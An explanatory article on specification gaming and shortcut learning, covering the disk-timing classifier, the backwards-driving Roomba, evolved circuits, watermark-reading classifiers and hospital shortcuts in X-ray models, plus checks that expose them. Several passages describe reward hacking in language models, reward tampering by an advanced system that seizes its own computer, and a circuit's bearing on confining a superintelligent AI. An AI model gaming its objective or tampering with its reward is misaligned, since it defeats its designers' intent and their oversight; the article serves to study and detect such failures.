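# Specification gaming and unintended shortcuts: the image classifier that timed the disk, the Roomba that drove backwards, and cases like them

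## What does it mean for a learning system to game its specification?

Specification gaming is behaviour by a machine learning system that satisfies the literal objective its designers set without achieving the outcome they wanted. Researchers have reported it in robots, game-playing programs, simulated creatures and language models. The objective is usually a number that a computer can calculate, such as a game score or the share of pictures labelled correctly. Gaming can occur when something other than the intended behaviour improves that number. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who copies correct homework answers from someone else and gets high marks without learning anything.

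Two cases are often cited. The first involves an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list of cases, the classifier evolved a way to infer the right labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive. A user named Ierymenko reported this in a 2013 comment on the forum Hacker News. The second involves a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. A Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh connected it to a neural network that was rewarded for speed and penalised for any bump the sensors detected. The robot began driving backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back.

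### How the systems learn

The known cases come mostly from supervised classification, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and it helps to know roughly what happens inside each.

Supervised classification starts from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". The model (often a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units) guesses a label for each example. A formula called the loss turns its mistakes into a single number, which is larger when the guesses are worse. Training adjusts the model's internal settings a little at a time to reduce the loss. Rudner and Toner (2021) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that the designer wants a model that classifies any image correctly, but can only specify one that misclassifies as few images as possible in a particular collection. The number of misclassified images in that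 collection is a proxy, meaning a quantity the computer can measure that stands in for what the designer cares about.

A model could get a perfect score on its training images by memorising them. To catch this, researchers use a held-out test: they set aside a random part of the data before training and check the finished model on it. This works well against memorisation, but because the split is random, the held-out images share every habit and accident of how people collected the training images.

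*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out images that followed the same pattern, but its performance dropped to random guessing on images that broke it, because it had learned to classify by position rather than shape. At least three rules would have passed the held-out test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended rule. The network's design also matters. The paper notes that a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, could not have taken this shortcut.

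In the homework analogy, the held-out test is a second sheet of new questions, which the student answers at the same desk next to the same classmate. A student who had memorised the first sheet would fail it, but one who copies from the classmate would still do well.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, without labelled answers. It acts in an environment, such as a video game or a real room, and receives a number called the reward. The designer writes the reward function, the rule that calculates this number. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI research, give the example of a cleaning robot. Its designer wants everything put back where it belongs, but if the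 reward function penalises only visible clutter, the robot could end up hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

A made-up example shows why hiding objects can score better than tidying them. Suppose ten objects lie on the floor, and each minute the robot loses one point for every object that was in view when the minute began. If it puts them away properly, one per minute, it loses 10 points in the first minute, 9 in the second, and so on down to 1, for a total of 55. If it shoves them all under the table in the first minute, it loses only 10. A training method that works properly will settle on shoving, provided that the robot happens to try it during its trials.

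Evolutionary search is modeled on natural selection. According to Discover magazine, a genetic algorithm creates a random population of candidate solutions, tests each one, and selects the best to pass on their "genes" to the next generation. John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan created the first genetic algorithms in the 1960s, with sets of variables that Discover says could "mate" and improve from one generation to the next. Offspring combine features of their parents, usually with a few random changes that provide new variation. The candidates can be nearly anything a computer can vary and score, including circuits, the bodies of simulated animals, and whole programs. The designer supplies a fitness function that calculates each candidate's score, called its fitness. This score determines which candidates survive, regardless of how they earned it.

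Some cases also combine methods. For example, a genetic algorithm applied to a classification task produced the classifier that exploited the hard drive, and its fitness measure was presumably the share of correct labels.

### The number and the intention

In all of these methods, the designer's goal reaches the system through a measured number and the accompanying data or environment. Training compares parameters, policies or candidates by loss, reward or fitness, and the system is given no separate statement of what the task is for. Language models are a harder case because they also take instructions in plain words. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy optimises the reward as implemented, so engineers have to log measures of the real task separately. If they watch only the reward, a robot that tidies and a robot that hides the mess both look like progress.

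Rudner and Toner distinguish three kinds of specification, using the example of a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, which is for the robot to get the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does. In these terms, gaming means that the robot's behaviour scores well on the design specification and badly on the ideal one.

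Rudner and Toner give reasons to think that writing down the ideal goal is hard in general. Complex goals are difficult to translate into simple equations. Systems also struggle to learn from goals that take a long time or many steps to reach, so designers are tempted to reward something that comes sooner. Once in use, a system may also meet situations that no designer foresaw. Many proxies are still good enough, and Rudner and Toner note that much of the field's recent progress came on tasks where a decent proxy was relatively easy to find. For instance, predicting the next word of a text has proved a powerful though imperfect proxy for giving a sensible response.

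The general problem is older than machine learning and is known as Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, homework marks are a fair guide to learning only as long as students mostly do the homework themselves.

### Which behaviours count

When DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna started the public list in April 2018, she defined specification gaming as finding a solution that literally satisfies the stated objective but fails to solve the problem as the designer intended. She included both reinforcement learning agents that exploit a reward function and evolutionary algorithms that exploit a fitness function. She admitted that the category was somewhat vague, and required that the behaviour clearly be a hack, not just a poor solution.

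The 2020 post by Krakovna and colleagues defines specification gaming, in wording most later writers repeat, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This short form leaves out the condition that the solution be a hack, which helps distinguish gaming from ordinary failure. If a student studies honestly and gets half the answers wrong, nobody would call that poor solution gaming, because the student has failed by the teacher's own measure. Likewise, a robot that falls over and earns nothing has not gamed its specification. A student who copies the answers, however, gets full marks. So a high score, or at least a better score than honest effort would have earned, is part of what makes something a hack.

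It is harder to draw the line between a hack and a clever solution. Suppose a student finds a valid method that the teacher had never thought of. This also gets full marks, but the teacher would be delighted. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move startled human experts and proved pivotal. They place such moves on a spectrum with undesirable solutions and concede that there is no objective way to tell them apart. That seems right, and it means that applying the definition requires knowing what the designer wanted as well as how the system behaved, though designers do not always know what they want until they see the result.

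Krakovna and colleagues also argue that finding a loophole is a good sign if someone only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can find high-scoring behaviour, but a failure if they want the job done. They blame that failure on the specification, not the algorithm. They add that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed, so a slightly wrong specification can give acceptable results until the algorithm improves.

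"Specification" here covers the reward function, the training environment, any extra rewards the designer adds to help learning, the labelled data a classifier learns from, and the tests a program has to pass. This broad definition matters because the written objective can be sensible while something around it is wrong. For example, a bug in a simulator's physics can let an agent make impossible movements, which a reward for speed then favours.

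### Names for the same thing, and for nearly the same thing

"Reward hacking" is the most common alternative name for specification gaming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats the two under one heading and describes reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. One example is a language model that learns to write long explanations because the reward model, which scores its answers, associates length with quality. The name fits any system with a reward, including the Roomba, but is a bit awkward for systems that have a fitness function or a loss.

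Some researchers distinguish "reward hacking" from "specification gaming" by when the behaviour happens. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of language models that work through a problem before answering, links "reward hacking" to models that learn to exploit a faulty reward during training. It reserves "deployment-time specification gaming" for models that exploit flaws in a task once they are in use. The paper accepts that reward hacking in training may often cause the behaviour in use, so the distinction is more a way to divide up research than a claim that the two are unrelated.

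Reward tampering is a narrower term for cases where an agent interferes with whatever holds or calculates its reward. In the extreme case that Krakovna and colleagues imagine, a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. The cleaning robot that hides the clutter isn't tampering, because it exploits the reward function as written without changing it.

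The term "shortcut learning" comes from the study of classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on the training data and the held-out test but fails when conditions change, like the rule that sorted stars from moons by position. On the broad reading of "specification", this is a form of specification gaming, since the network fits the labelled images without learning what its designers wanted. But the classifier's objective, to label the pictures correctly, was fine, and more varied pictures would have ruled out the positional rule. The cleaning robot's reward function only penalises visible clutter, so training the robot on more floors and objects would not fix the problem.

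Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, thinks this difference matters a great deal. He argues that better data cannot repair a wrong reward function, and he worries more about systems that pursue the wrong goal well than about systems that perform poorly because people collected data carelessly. Yet he lists the classifier that read its answers off the hard drive under faulty goals rather than biased data, which is debatable. If its fitness really was the share of correct labels, the goal was sound, and the fault lay in how somebody had stored the files.

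## How could an image classifier score well without looking at the picture?

Most people who know about the classifier that exploited the hard drive know it from the one-line "Timing attack" entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*. The entry cites Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which has a nearly identical line and links to an August 2013 comment by Adam Ierymenko.

The discussion he joined was about a Slate article on Microsoft, which ranked its employees against one another. *The Poisonous Employee-Ranking System That Helps Explain Microsoft’s Decline*, a page on the Hungarian forum HUP, quotes a passage in which employees and their supervisors, reviewed every six months, focus on short-term results at the expense of innovation. A story about a program that earned its score the wrong way would have suited that discussion.

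In computer security, a "timing attack" means working out something hidden from how long a computer takes to do a job. The one-line version omits what the pictures showed, how accurate the classifier was, and how a program meant for looking at pictures came to measure time. The explanation below is therefore a reconstruction based on how hard drives and genetic algorithms generally work, and Ierymenko's program may have differed in its details.

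### How a hard drive could give away the answer

An older type of hard drive stores data on spinning magnetic disks and reads it with a small head on an arm that moves across the surface. To read a file, the drive moves the head to the right track and waits for the data to rotate underneath it. Each step can take several milliseconds (thousandths of a second), and the head takes longer to reach a distant track than a near one.

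Pictures of different classes could end up on different parts of the disk. Suppose somebody copies a folder of cat pictures to an empty drive, and then a folder of dog pictures. The computer will tend to put the cat pictures on one stretch of the disk and the dog pictures on another. Suppose also that the disk's read head returns to the same spot before each picture, perhaps because the program records its previous answer in a log file stored near the cat pictures. The cat pictures will then usually load sooner than the dog pictures, whatever they show.

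If the disk head stays where it last read, the delay is less informative. A short delay then suggests that the new picture belongs to the same class as the previous one, and a long delay suggests that the class has changed. A program that remembers its last answer could still use the delay, but one misjudged delay would make the following answers wrong too, until another mistake corrected them.

The program also needs a way to measure the delay, and an ordinary neural network classifier doesn't have one. The classifier receives a grid of numbers for the colours in the picture and calculates a label from them. The wait for the disk is over before the calculation starts, and none of the numbers depend on how long it lasted.

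An evolved program can have more freedom. Pike (2025) works on classifiers of this kind in *Image classification by evolving bytecode*, evolving the low-level instructions that a simulated computer carries out. If one of the available instructions read the clock, a program could time how long each picture takes to load. It could also do this by accident. For instance, a program that runs a counting loop while the picture loads would reach a higher count after a slow load, and the rest of the program could use that count like any other number.

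Operating systems keep recently read files in memory, where the computer can get them almost instantly. A genetic algorithm tests many candidates on the same pictures, so the disk delays could disappear after the first pass. The story therefore probably requires a collection too large to fit in memory, or a program that went back to the disk each time. Either is plausible for a computer from 2013 or earlier, but a modern computer with a lot of memory and no spinning disk would be much less likely to give the same result.

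### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the collection has 500 cat pictures and 500 dog pictures. A cat picture takes 4 ms to read on average, and a dog picture takes 9 ms. The read times for each animal follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 ms, so about two-thirds fall within 1.5 ms of that animal's average. The evolved program outputs "cat" if the read took less than 6.5 ms and "dog" if it took longer.

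The 6.5 ms threshold is 2.5 ms from both averages, or 2.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.67 standard deviations. On a bell curve, about 95.2% of values lie below a point that far above the average. So the program mislabels about 24 of the 500 cats as dogs because they arrive too late, and about 24 of the 500 dogs as cats because they arrive too early. It gets about 952 of the 1,000 pictures right without using their pixels.

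A real disk would probably be noisier than this. At 7,200 turns a minute, one turn takes 8.3 ms, so the wait for the data to come round can be anything from 0 to 8.3 ms. With the same averages and that much spread, the threshold would be about 80% accurate, down from 95% but still far better than guessing.

Evolution wouldn't have to find the 6.5 ms threshold in one step either. With the original noise of 1.5 ms, different thresholds give these scores:

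| Threshold | Cats right | Dogs right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 9% | almost 100% | 55% |
| 4 ms | 50% | almost 100% | 75% |
| 5 ms | 75% | almost 100% | 87% |
| 6.5 ms | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A program that guesses at random gets about 50%, and on 1,000 pictures its score typically varies by only about 1.6 percentage points. So even a candidate with the poor threshold of 2 ms would stand out, and the genetic algorithm would probably keep it. Some of its offspring would have slightly higher thresholds and score better still. After enough generations, the population would have a good threshold, even though no part of the process used any knowledge of disks.

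Telling cats from dogs by their appearance requires combining thousands of pixel values in a useful way, whereas the timing rule only compares two numbers. Selection would probably produce the timing rule first. Once some candidates score 95% that way, a crude classifier that scores 60% by using the images won't survive long enough to improve.

Suppose the researcher had kept back 200 of the pictures as a test set. They sit on the same disk in the same two stretches as the rest. The cat pictures still arrive after about 4 ms and the dog pictures after about 9 ms, so the program still gets about 95% right, or 190 of the 200. The researcher could easily take this as proof that the program recognises cats.

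If all the pictures are loaded into memory before the test, each one arrives in much less than a millisecond, wherever it was on the disk. That is always below the threshold, so the program outputs "cat" 1,000 times and scores only 50%, getting every cat right and every dog wrong. Checking each class separately helps here, because the same program would have scored 90% overall if 90% of the pictures had been cats.

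### Checks that would expose the trick

Preloading is one of several ways to distinguish a program that recognises pictures from one that times the disk. In the next table, both programs start with 95% accuracy on equal numbers of cats and dogs.

| Test | Program that times the disk | Program that recognises pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures on the original disk | 95% | 95% |
| Same pictures, but in random order on the disk | about 50% | 95% |
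| All pictures already in memory | 50% | 95% |
| Plain grey pictures in place of the originals, same file sizes and positions | 95% | 50% |

The grey pictures are probably the most convincing check, because they remove everything the program should be using. A classifier that uses only the picture can't tell a cat from a dog when both are plain grey squares. The check also works when the researcher doesn't know where the leak is, whereas preloading only makes sense if they already suspect the disk.

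Moving to another machine is not entirely reliable. If somebody copies the cat folder and then the dog folder to a second spinning disk, the classes will probably end up on separate parts of the disk again, and the trick could still work with a slightly worse threshold. A solid-state drive would be a better choice because it has no moving head.

The most natural way to prevent the problem is to save the pictures in random order. This would break the link between class and position, so no trick that depends on position would work. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a rule that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich took from a mishap with his own insect photographs: "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for!" In this case, randomizing would work even if nobody knew about heads and tracks.

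Timing leaks are familiar to security researchers, who use the term side channel for a physical trace of a computation, such as its timing, that carries information nobody meant to provide. For example, some object detectors propose boxes that might contain an object and then filter out the overlapping ones. This filtering takes longer when there are more boxes, so the running time can reveal something about the picture. Machine learning is useful for reading such traces, and *When Machine Learning Tells the Wrong Story* (2024) looks back on a hardware security paper about an attack that used it to do so. Those attackers look for the leak on purpose, but in Ierymenko's case selection for accuracy seems to have been enough to find one.

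### Mushrooms in alternating order

In another case, according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, researchers evolved neural networks to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but the two kinds appeared in alternating order. The networks relied on that order and didn't learn any features of the mushrooms. The entry traces the case to a 2015 paper by Ellefsen and colleagues on how neural modularity helps organisms evolve to learn new skills without forgetting old ones. It credits the story to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with artificial evolution.

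If the mushrooms alternate between edible and poisonous, a network only has to give the opposite of its last answer each time. If its first answer is right, the rest will be too. This takes one bit of memory, and the network can ignore the mushrooms themselves. A network with no memory from one mushroom to the next couldn't do this, just as a network that only receives pixels couldn't time a disk.

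Testing the network on new mushrooms wouldn't reveal the problem if the researchers presented those alternately too, because it would still get 100%. If the order were random, it would be right about half the time.

This trick is less fragile than timing the disk, because the order of the examples is part of the experiment's software and doesn't depend on particular hardware. The networks would behave the same way on another computer or with the mushrooms loaded into memory first. It is also a more ordinary mistake. Machine learning researchers routinely shuffle their training data, partly so that its order can't affect what the model learns, whereas few people would think of a file's position as something a classifier could use.

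### A circuit that needed its disconnected parts

Adrian Thompson's 1996 experiment shows that evolution can use physical effects that don't appear in a design. He wanted to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used an FPGA, a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange, so the genetic algorithm could test each candidate as a real circuit.

*A.I. gone wrong*, a thread on the forum of the programming site The Daily WTF, includes a popular account of the experiment. Thompson limited the evolving circuit to an area of ten by ten cells and left out the clock, the regular pulse that normally keeps the parts of a chip in step. These limits made it hard to tell the two tones apart. A 1 kHz tone repeats every thousandth of a second and a 10 kHz tone every ten-thousandth, while logic gates, the basic switches of a digital chip, react in billionths of a second.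 The circuit had to produce slow behaviour from very fast parts without a clock to measure time.

After slightly more than 4,000 generations, the chip worked, with its output dropping to zero volts for the low tone and rising to five volts for the high one. According to the account, after a few hundred more generations it could also respond to the spoken words "stop" and "go".

Thompson found that the circuit used only 37 of the 100 cells, many of them in feedback loops. Five of the cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet when he disabled any one of them, the circuit could no longer tell the tones apart. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Thompson suggested that these cells might influence the rest through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, where a changing current in one part of a chip disturbs another part nearby. rkagerer,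 a commenter on Hacker News, recalls that the circuit ran some transistors outside their normal range. In the popular account, the chip similarly used states between on and off as well as fully on and off ones.

A circuit diagram would not show these effects. Engineers normally try to keep them small enough to ignore, so that the same design works on every chip of the same type. But Thompson's genetic algorithm scored candidates on one particular chip, so it favored any effect that reliably helped on that chip.

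The evolved circuit depended heavily on the conditions in which it had evolved. It didn't work reliably on other chips of the same type. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reports that, between 23 and 43 °C, it worked perfectly only across the ten-degree range that the room had gone through during the two weeks of evolution. It also got worse when Thompson moved it to a different part of the same chip. Further evolution adapted it to the new position, but it then had trouble in the original one.

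Unlike the disk classifier, which could ignore the picture because the delay revealed the answer, Thompson's circuit had to use the tone. The unintended effects helped it process that input, so it did solve the problem, though only on one chip in one room.

Whether that counts as specification gaming depends on what Thompson wanted. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes the circuit because it exploited peculiarities of the hardware. Someone who needed a tone detector to manufacture would be disappointed with it. But according to the popular account, Thompson chose a small chip without a clock because he hoped for a novel solution, and he got one, so it seems strange to say that the experiment failed to achieve the intended outcome. It is more useful as support for the disk story, since it shows that evolution can use a physical detail that nobody had thought of as part of the problem.

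### The radio that was meant to be an oscillator

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an experiment in which they tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily rising and falling voltage. Digital watches and computers use oscillators to keep time. According to AI Futures' *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended*, the evolved circuit did produce an oscillating signal, but it didn't look like an oscillator. It worked as a kind of radio receiver and picked up the signal from a nearby computer.

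Computers give off weak radio waves at steady frequencies, and any piece of wire or metal track can act as an aerial. A circuit that happens to pick up one of these waves and amplify it slightly will have a faint oscillation at its output. If the fitness function only measures the output voltage, it can't distinguish this oscillation from one the circuit generates itself. The circuit therefore scores better than one with no oscillation, and descendants that amplify the signal more will score higher still.

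AI Futures finds the case particularly worrying for proposals to keep a superintelligent AI physically confined, with a single narrow channel to the outside world. The circuit is limited evidence for that worry, because it received a signal that was already in the room, and nothing in the story suggests that it could have sent one. But two engineers overlooked a way for information to get into an apparatus they had built themselves, and anyone who designs a sealed system has to list every such way.

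A good objection to calling this gaming is that Bird and Layzell asked for an oscillation and got one. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* raises this point and considers whether the case is closer to dataset bias, where a model learns from an unrepresentative sample. On this reading, the laboratory was the sample, and the circuit worked properly in the only environment it had been exposed to.

Participants in *A.I. gone wrong* had a similar argument about whether such programs cheat. A user called Kian thought they couldn't, because cheating means breaking a rule and a program follows every rule anyone has formalised for it. Gąska replied that teachers had often told him off at school when he hadn't broken any rule. Both have a point, but specification gaming is defined by a gap between the stated objective and the intended outcome, not by a broken rule, so whether Bird and Layzell's case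 counts depends on what they wanted the oscillation for.

The radio would be useless in a watch, because it would stop as soon as the owner walked away from the computer, but it was fine if they only needed a steady signal on that workbench. That defence is weaker for the image classifier, even though it also gave correct answers where it evolved. Somebody had already labelled those pictures, and the only reason to build a classifier is to sort pictures that nobody has labelled yet. Those won't already be stored in the part of the disk that matches their category.

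## Do ordinary image classifiers take such shortcuts?

Ordinary image classifiers do take such shortcuts, even without access to a clock or a hard drive. A photograph contains things besides its subject, such as the background, the lighting, or a caption in the corner. If one of these tends to appear with a particular label in the training data, a classifier can score well by using it.

Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that seems to recognise cows well but fails when a cow stands on a beach. Most cows in its training pictures stood on grass, so grass was a good clue. Another network captioned a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Cows and sheep do spend most of their time on grass, so neither shortcut came from a mistake with the files.

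### Why training does not favour the intended rule

Suppose a collection has 500 pictures of cows on grass and 500 of camels on sand. One rule classifies by the animal's shape, and another by the colour of the ground. Both get all 1,000 pictures right, so the loss doesn't favour the shape rule. If 20 of the cows stand on sand instead, the ground rule still gets 98% right, and a large network might simply memorise the 20 exceptions.

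Only an out-of-distribution test, which uses pictures that differ systematically from the training data, can show which of the two rules the classifier learned. As with the stars and moons, a classifier using either rule could pass a held-out test from the same collection, called an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test.

Which rule a network learns depends partly on which is easier to learn. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network's design, the training data, the loss and the training procedure all affect how easy a rule is to learn. The most common loss for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual training procedure also favours simple rules. Many networks learn surface texture more easily than shape, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. A larger set of training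 images often contains the same patterns on a larger scale.

### Horses with a copyright tag

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, Pfungst showed in 1911 that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. He was responding to the questioner's posture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that machine learning researchers now use "Clever Hans" for models that rely on shortcuts.

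A well-known case also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises small patterns in each part of a picture. The other was a deep neural network, which has many layers. On horses, the two scored 80.45% and 81.60% in average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. These scores gave no sign that the two worked differently.

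The researchers then made relevance maps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the classifier's answer. Their method starts with the classifier's score for "horse" and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the score among the pixels so that their shares add up to the total. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag.

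*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs came from an automatic search of Flickr, and that the horse pictures very often had a watermark. Neither the organisers nor the participants noticed this for years.

To check the map, Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse picture, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. They pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, and the classifier labelled the car a horse. Erasing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network.

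However, only about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so the tag can't explain the whole score. When the researchers grouped similar relevance maps, they found that the classifier also used horses with riders, as well as hurdles and other show-jumping scenery. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* overstates the tag's role when it says that tags let the classifier identify horses "almost perfectly".

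The deep network had a different shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the software filled the margins by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced a strip of plain blue, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they inspected the maps by eye, and found it only by grouping them. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained another deep network on the same photographs and found that the watermark in one horse picture strongly influenced its answer, so deep networks can take the original shortcut too.

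### Pneumonia and the hospital

The medical cases are more worrying because the pictures come from real patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) provided 112,120, Mount Sinai in New York 42,396, and a network in Indiana 3,807. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's X-rays came mostly from inpatients too sick to go to the radiology department, and its labels also counted cases the radiologist had only mentioned as possible pneumonia.

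The study measures performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Scored on each of the original hospitals separately, it reached only 0.733 for the NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai. This suggests that the network wasn't much worse at reading X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 overstated its ability to read X-rays, because part of the task was telling Mount Sinai patients from NIH patients.

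A rule can predict pneumonia fairly well without the X-ray, by ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. In the two hospitals' data, about 91.5% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we pick one image with pneumonia and one without at random, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. There is a 25% chance that both are from the same hospital, in which case the rule is right half the time. This gives an AUC of roughly 0.73 + 0.25 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images.

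To use this rule, a network has to work out where an X-ray came from. The researchers trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token wouldn't have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

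This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. For that, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how it was split between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
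| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, knowing which hospital an image came from didn't help, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. As the rates became more unequal, it did better on images from the training hospitals, but it did worse in Indiana than with equal rates. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

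The results for networks trained at a single hospital were less clear. The NIH network's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but those drops could have been chance, as Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images. Performance was significantly worse at the unfamiliar hospital in three of five comparisons. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites the study as a case of reward hacking without reinforcement learning, and says the models did much worse on unfamiliar scans. That description fits the network trained on both hospitals but overstates the results of the five comparisons as a whole.

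Training and using a network at one hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department X-rays from inpatient ones with 100% accuracy, and the inpatients had pneumonia more often (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

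### COVID-19 and the source of the pictures

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. Hospitals had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients to share, so the groups often took positive cases from one source and negative cases from another. This is close to the worst possible way to collect training data, because any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the disease perfectly in that data.

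DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach to see what the networks learned. They combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first collection, even though the Spanish positive and negative cases came from the same region.

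The researchers considered other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network wasn't the cause. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only cases where a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it wasn't due only to Spanish patients who might have had the disease without visible signs in their lungs.

Relevance maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows added to the image, and the image's edges. To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which means the odds were multiplied by about a million. For the positive image, the log-odds fell by 5.63, which means the odds were divided by about 280. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.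 This test used only one pair of images, but a marker shouldn't change the odds that much.

### How to find a shortcut

The most direct check is to test the classifier on data from another site. This works even if nobody knows what the shortcut is, as long as the new site doesn't share it. But some shortcuts exist everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that detects the tube could do well at any hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both sites, a network could do well on the external test partly by recognising men.

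Another check is masking, which means covering part of the picture. Researchers can cover the object, which works like the plain grey pictures in the disk example, or cover everything else, so that the classifier can't use tags or backgrounds. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, from 2021, studies the second approach for chest X-rays, using one network to outline the lungs and another to classify what is inside the outline. It reports that another team, Bassi and Attux, used the same approach and still found signs of bias in the data. If so many regions of an X-ray can reveal the hospital, some of them probably lie within the lungs, which could explain this result.

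Relevance maps take little compute, and one map can be enough to expose a fault like the copyright tag. But they don't show what the network detected in the regions they highlight. If a map highlights a lung, the network might have detected signs of disease, or it might be relying on the fact that one hospital's images are sharper than another's. It therefore helps to follow up by editing the image, as in the experiments with the tag and the markers.

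*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 paper, presents a way to look for less visible shortcuts. Its "detectives" are classifiers that each respond to a single suspected shortcut, such as sharpness, and cannot detect any other kind. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

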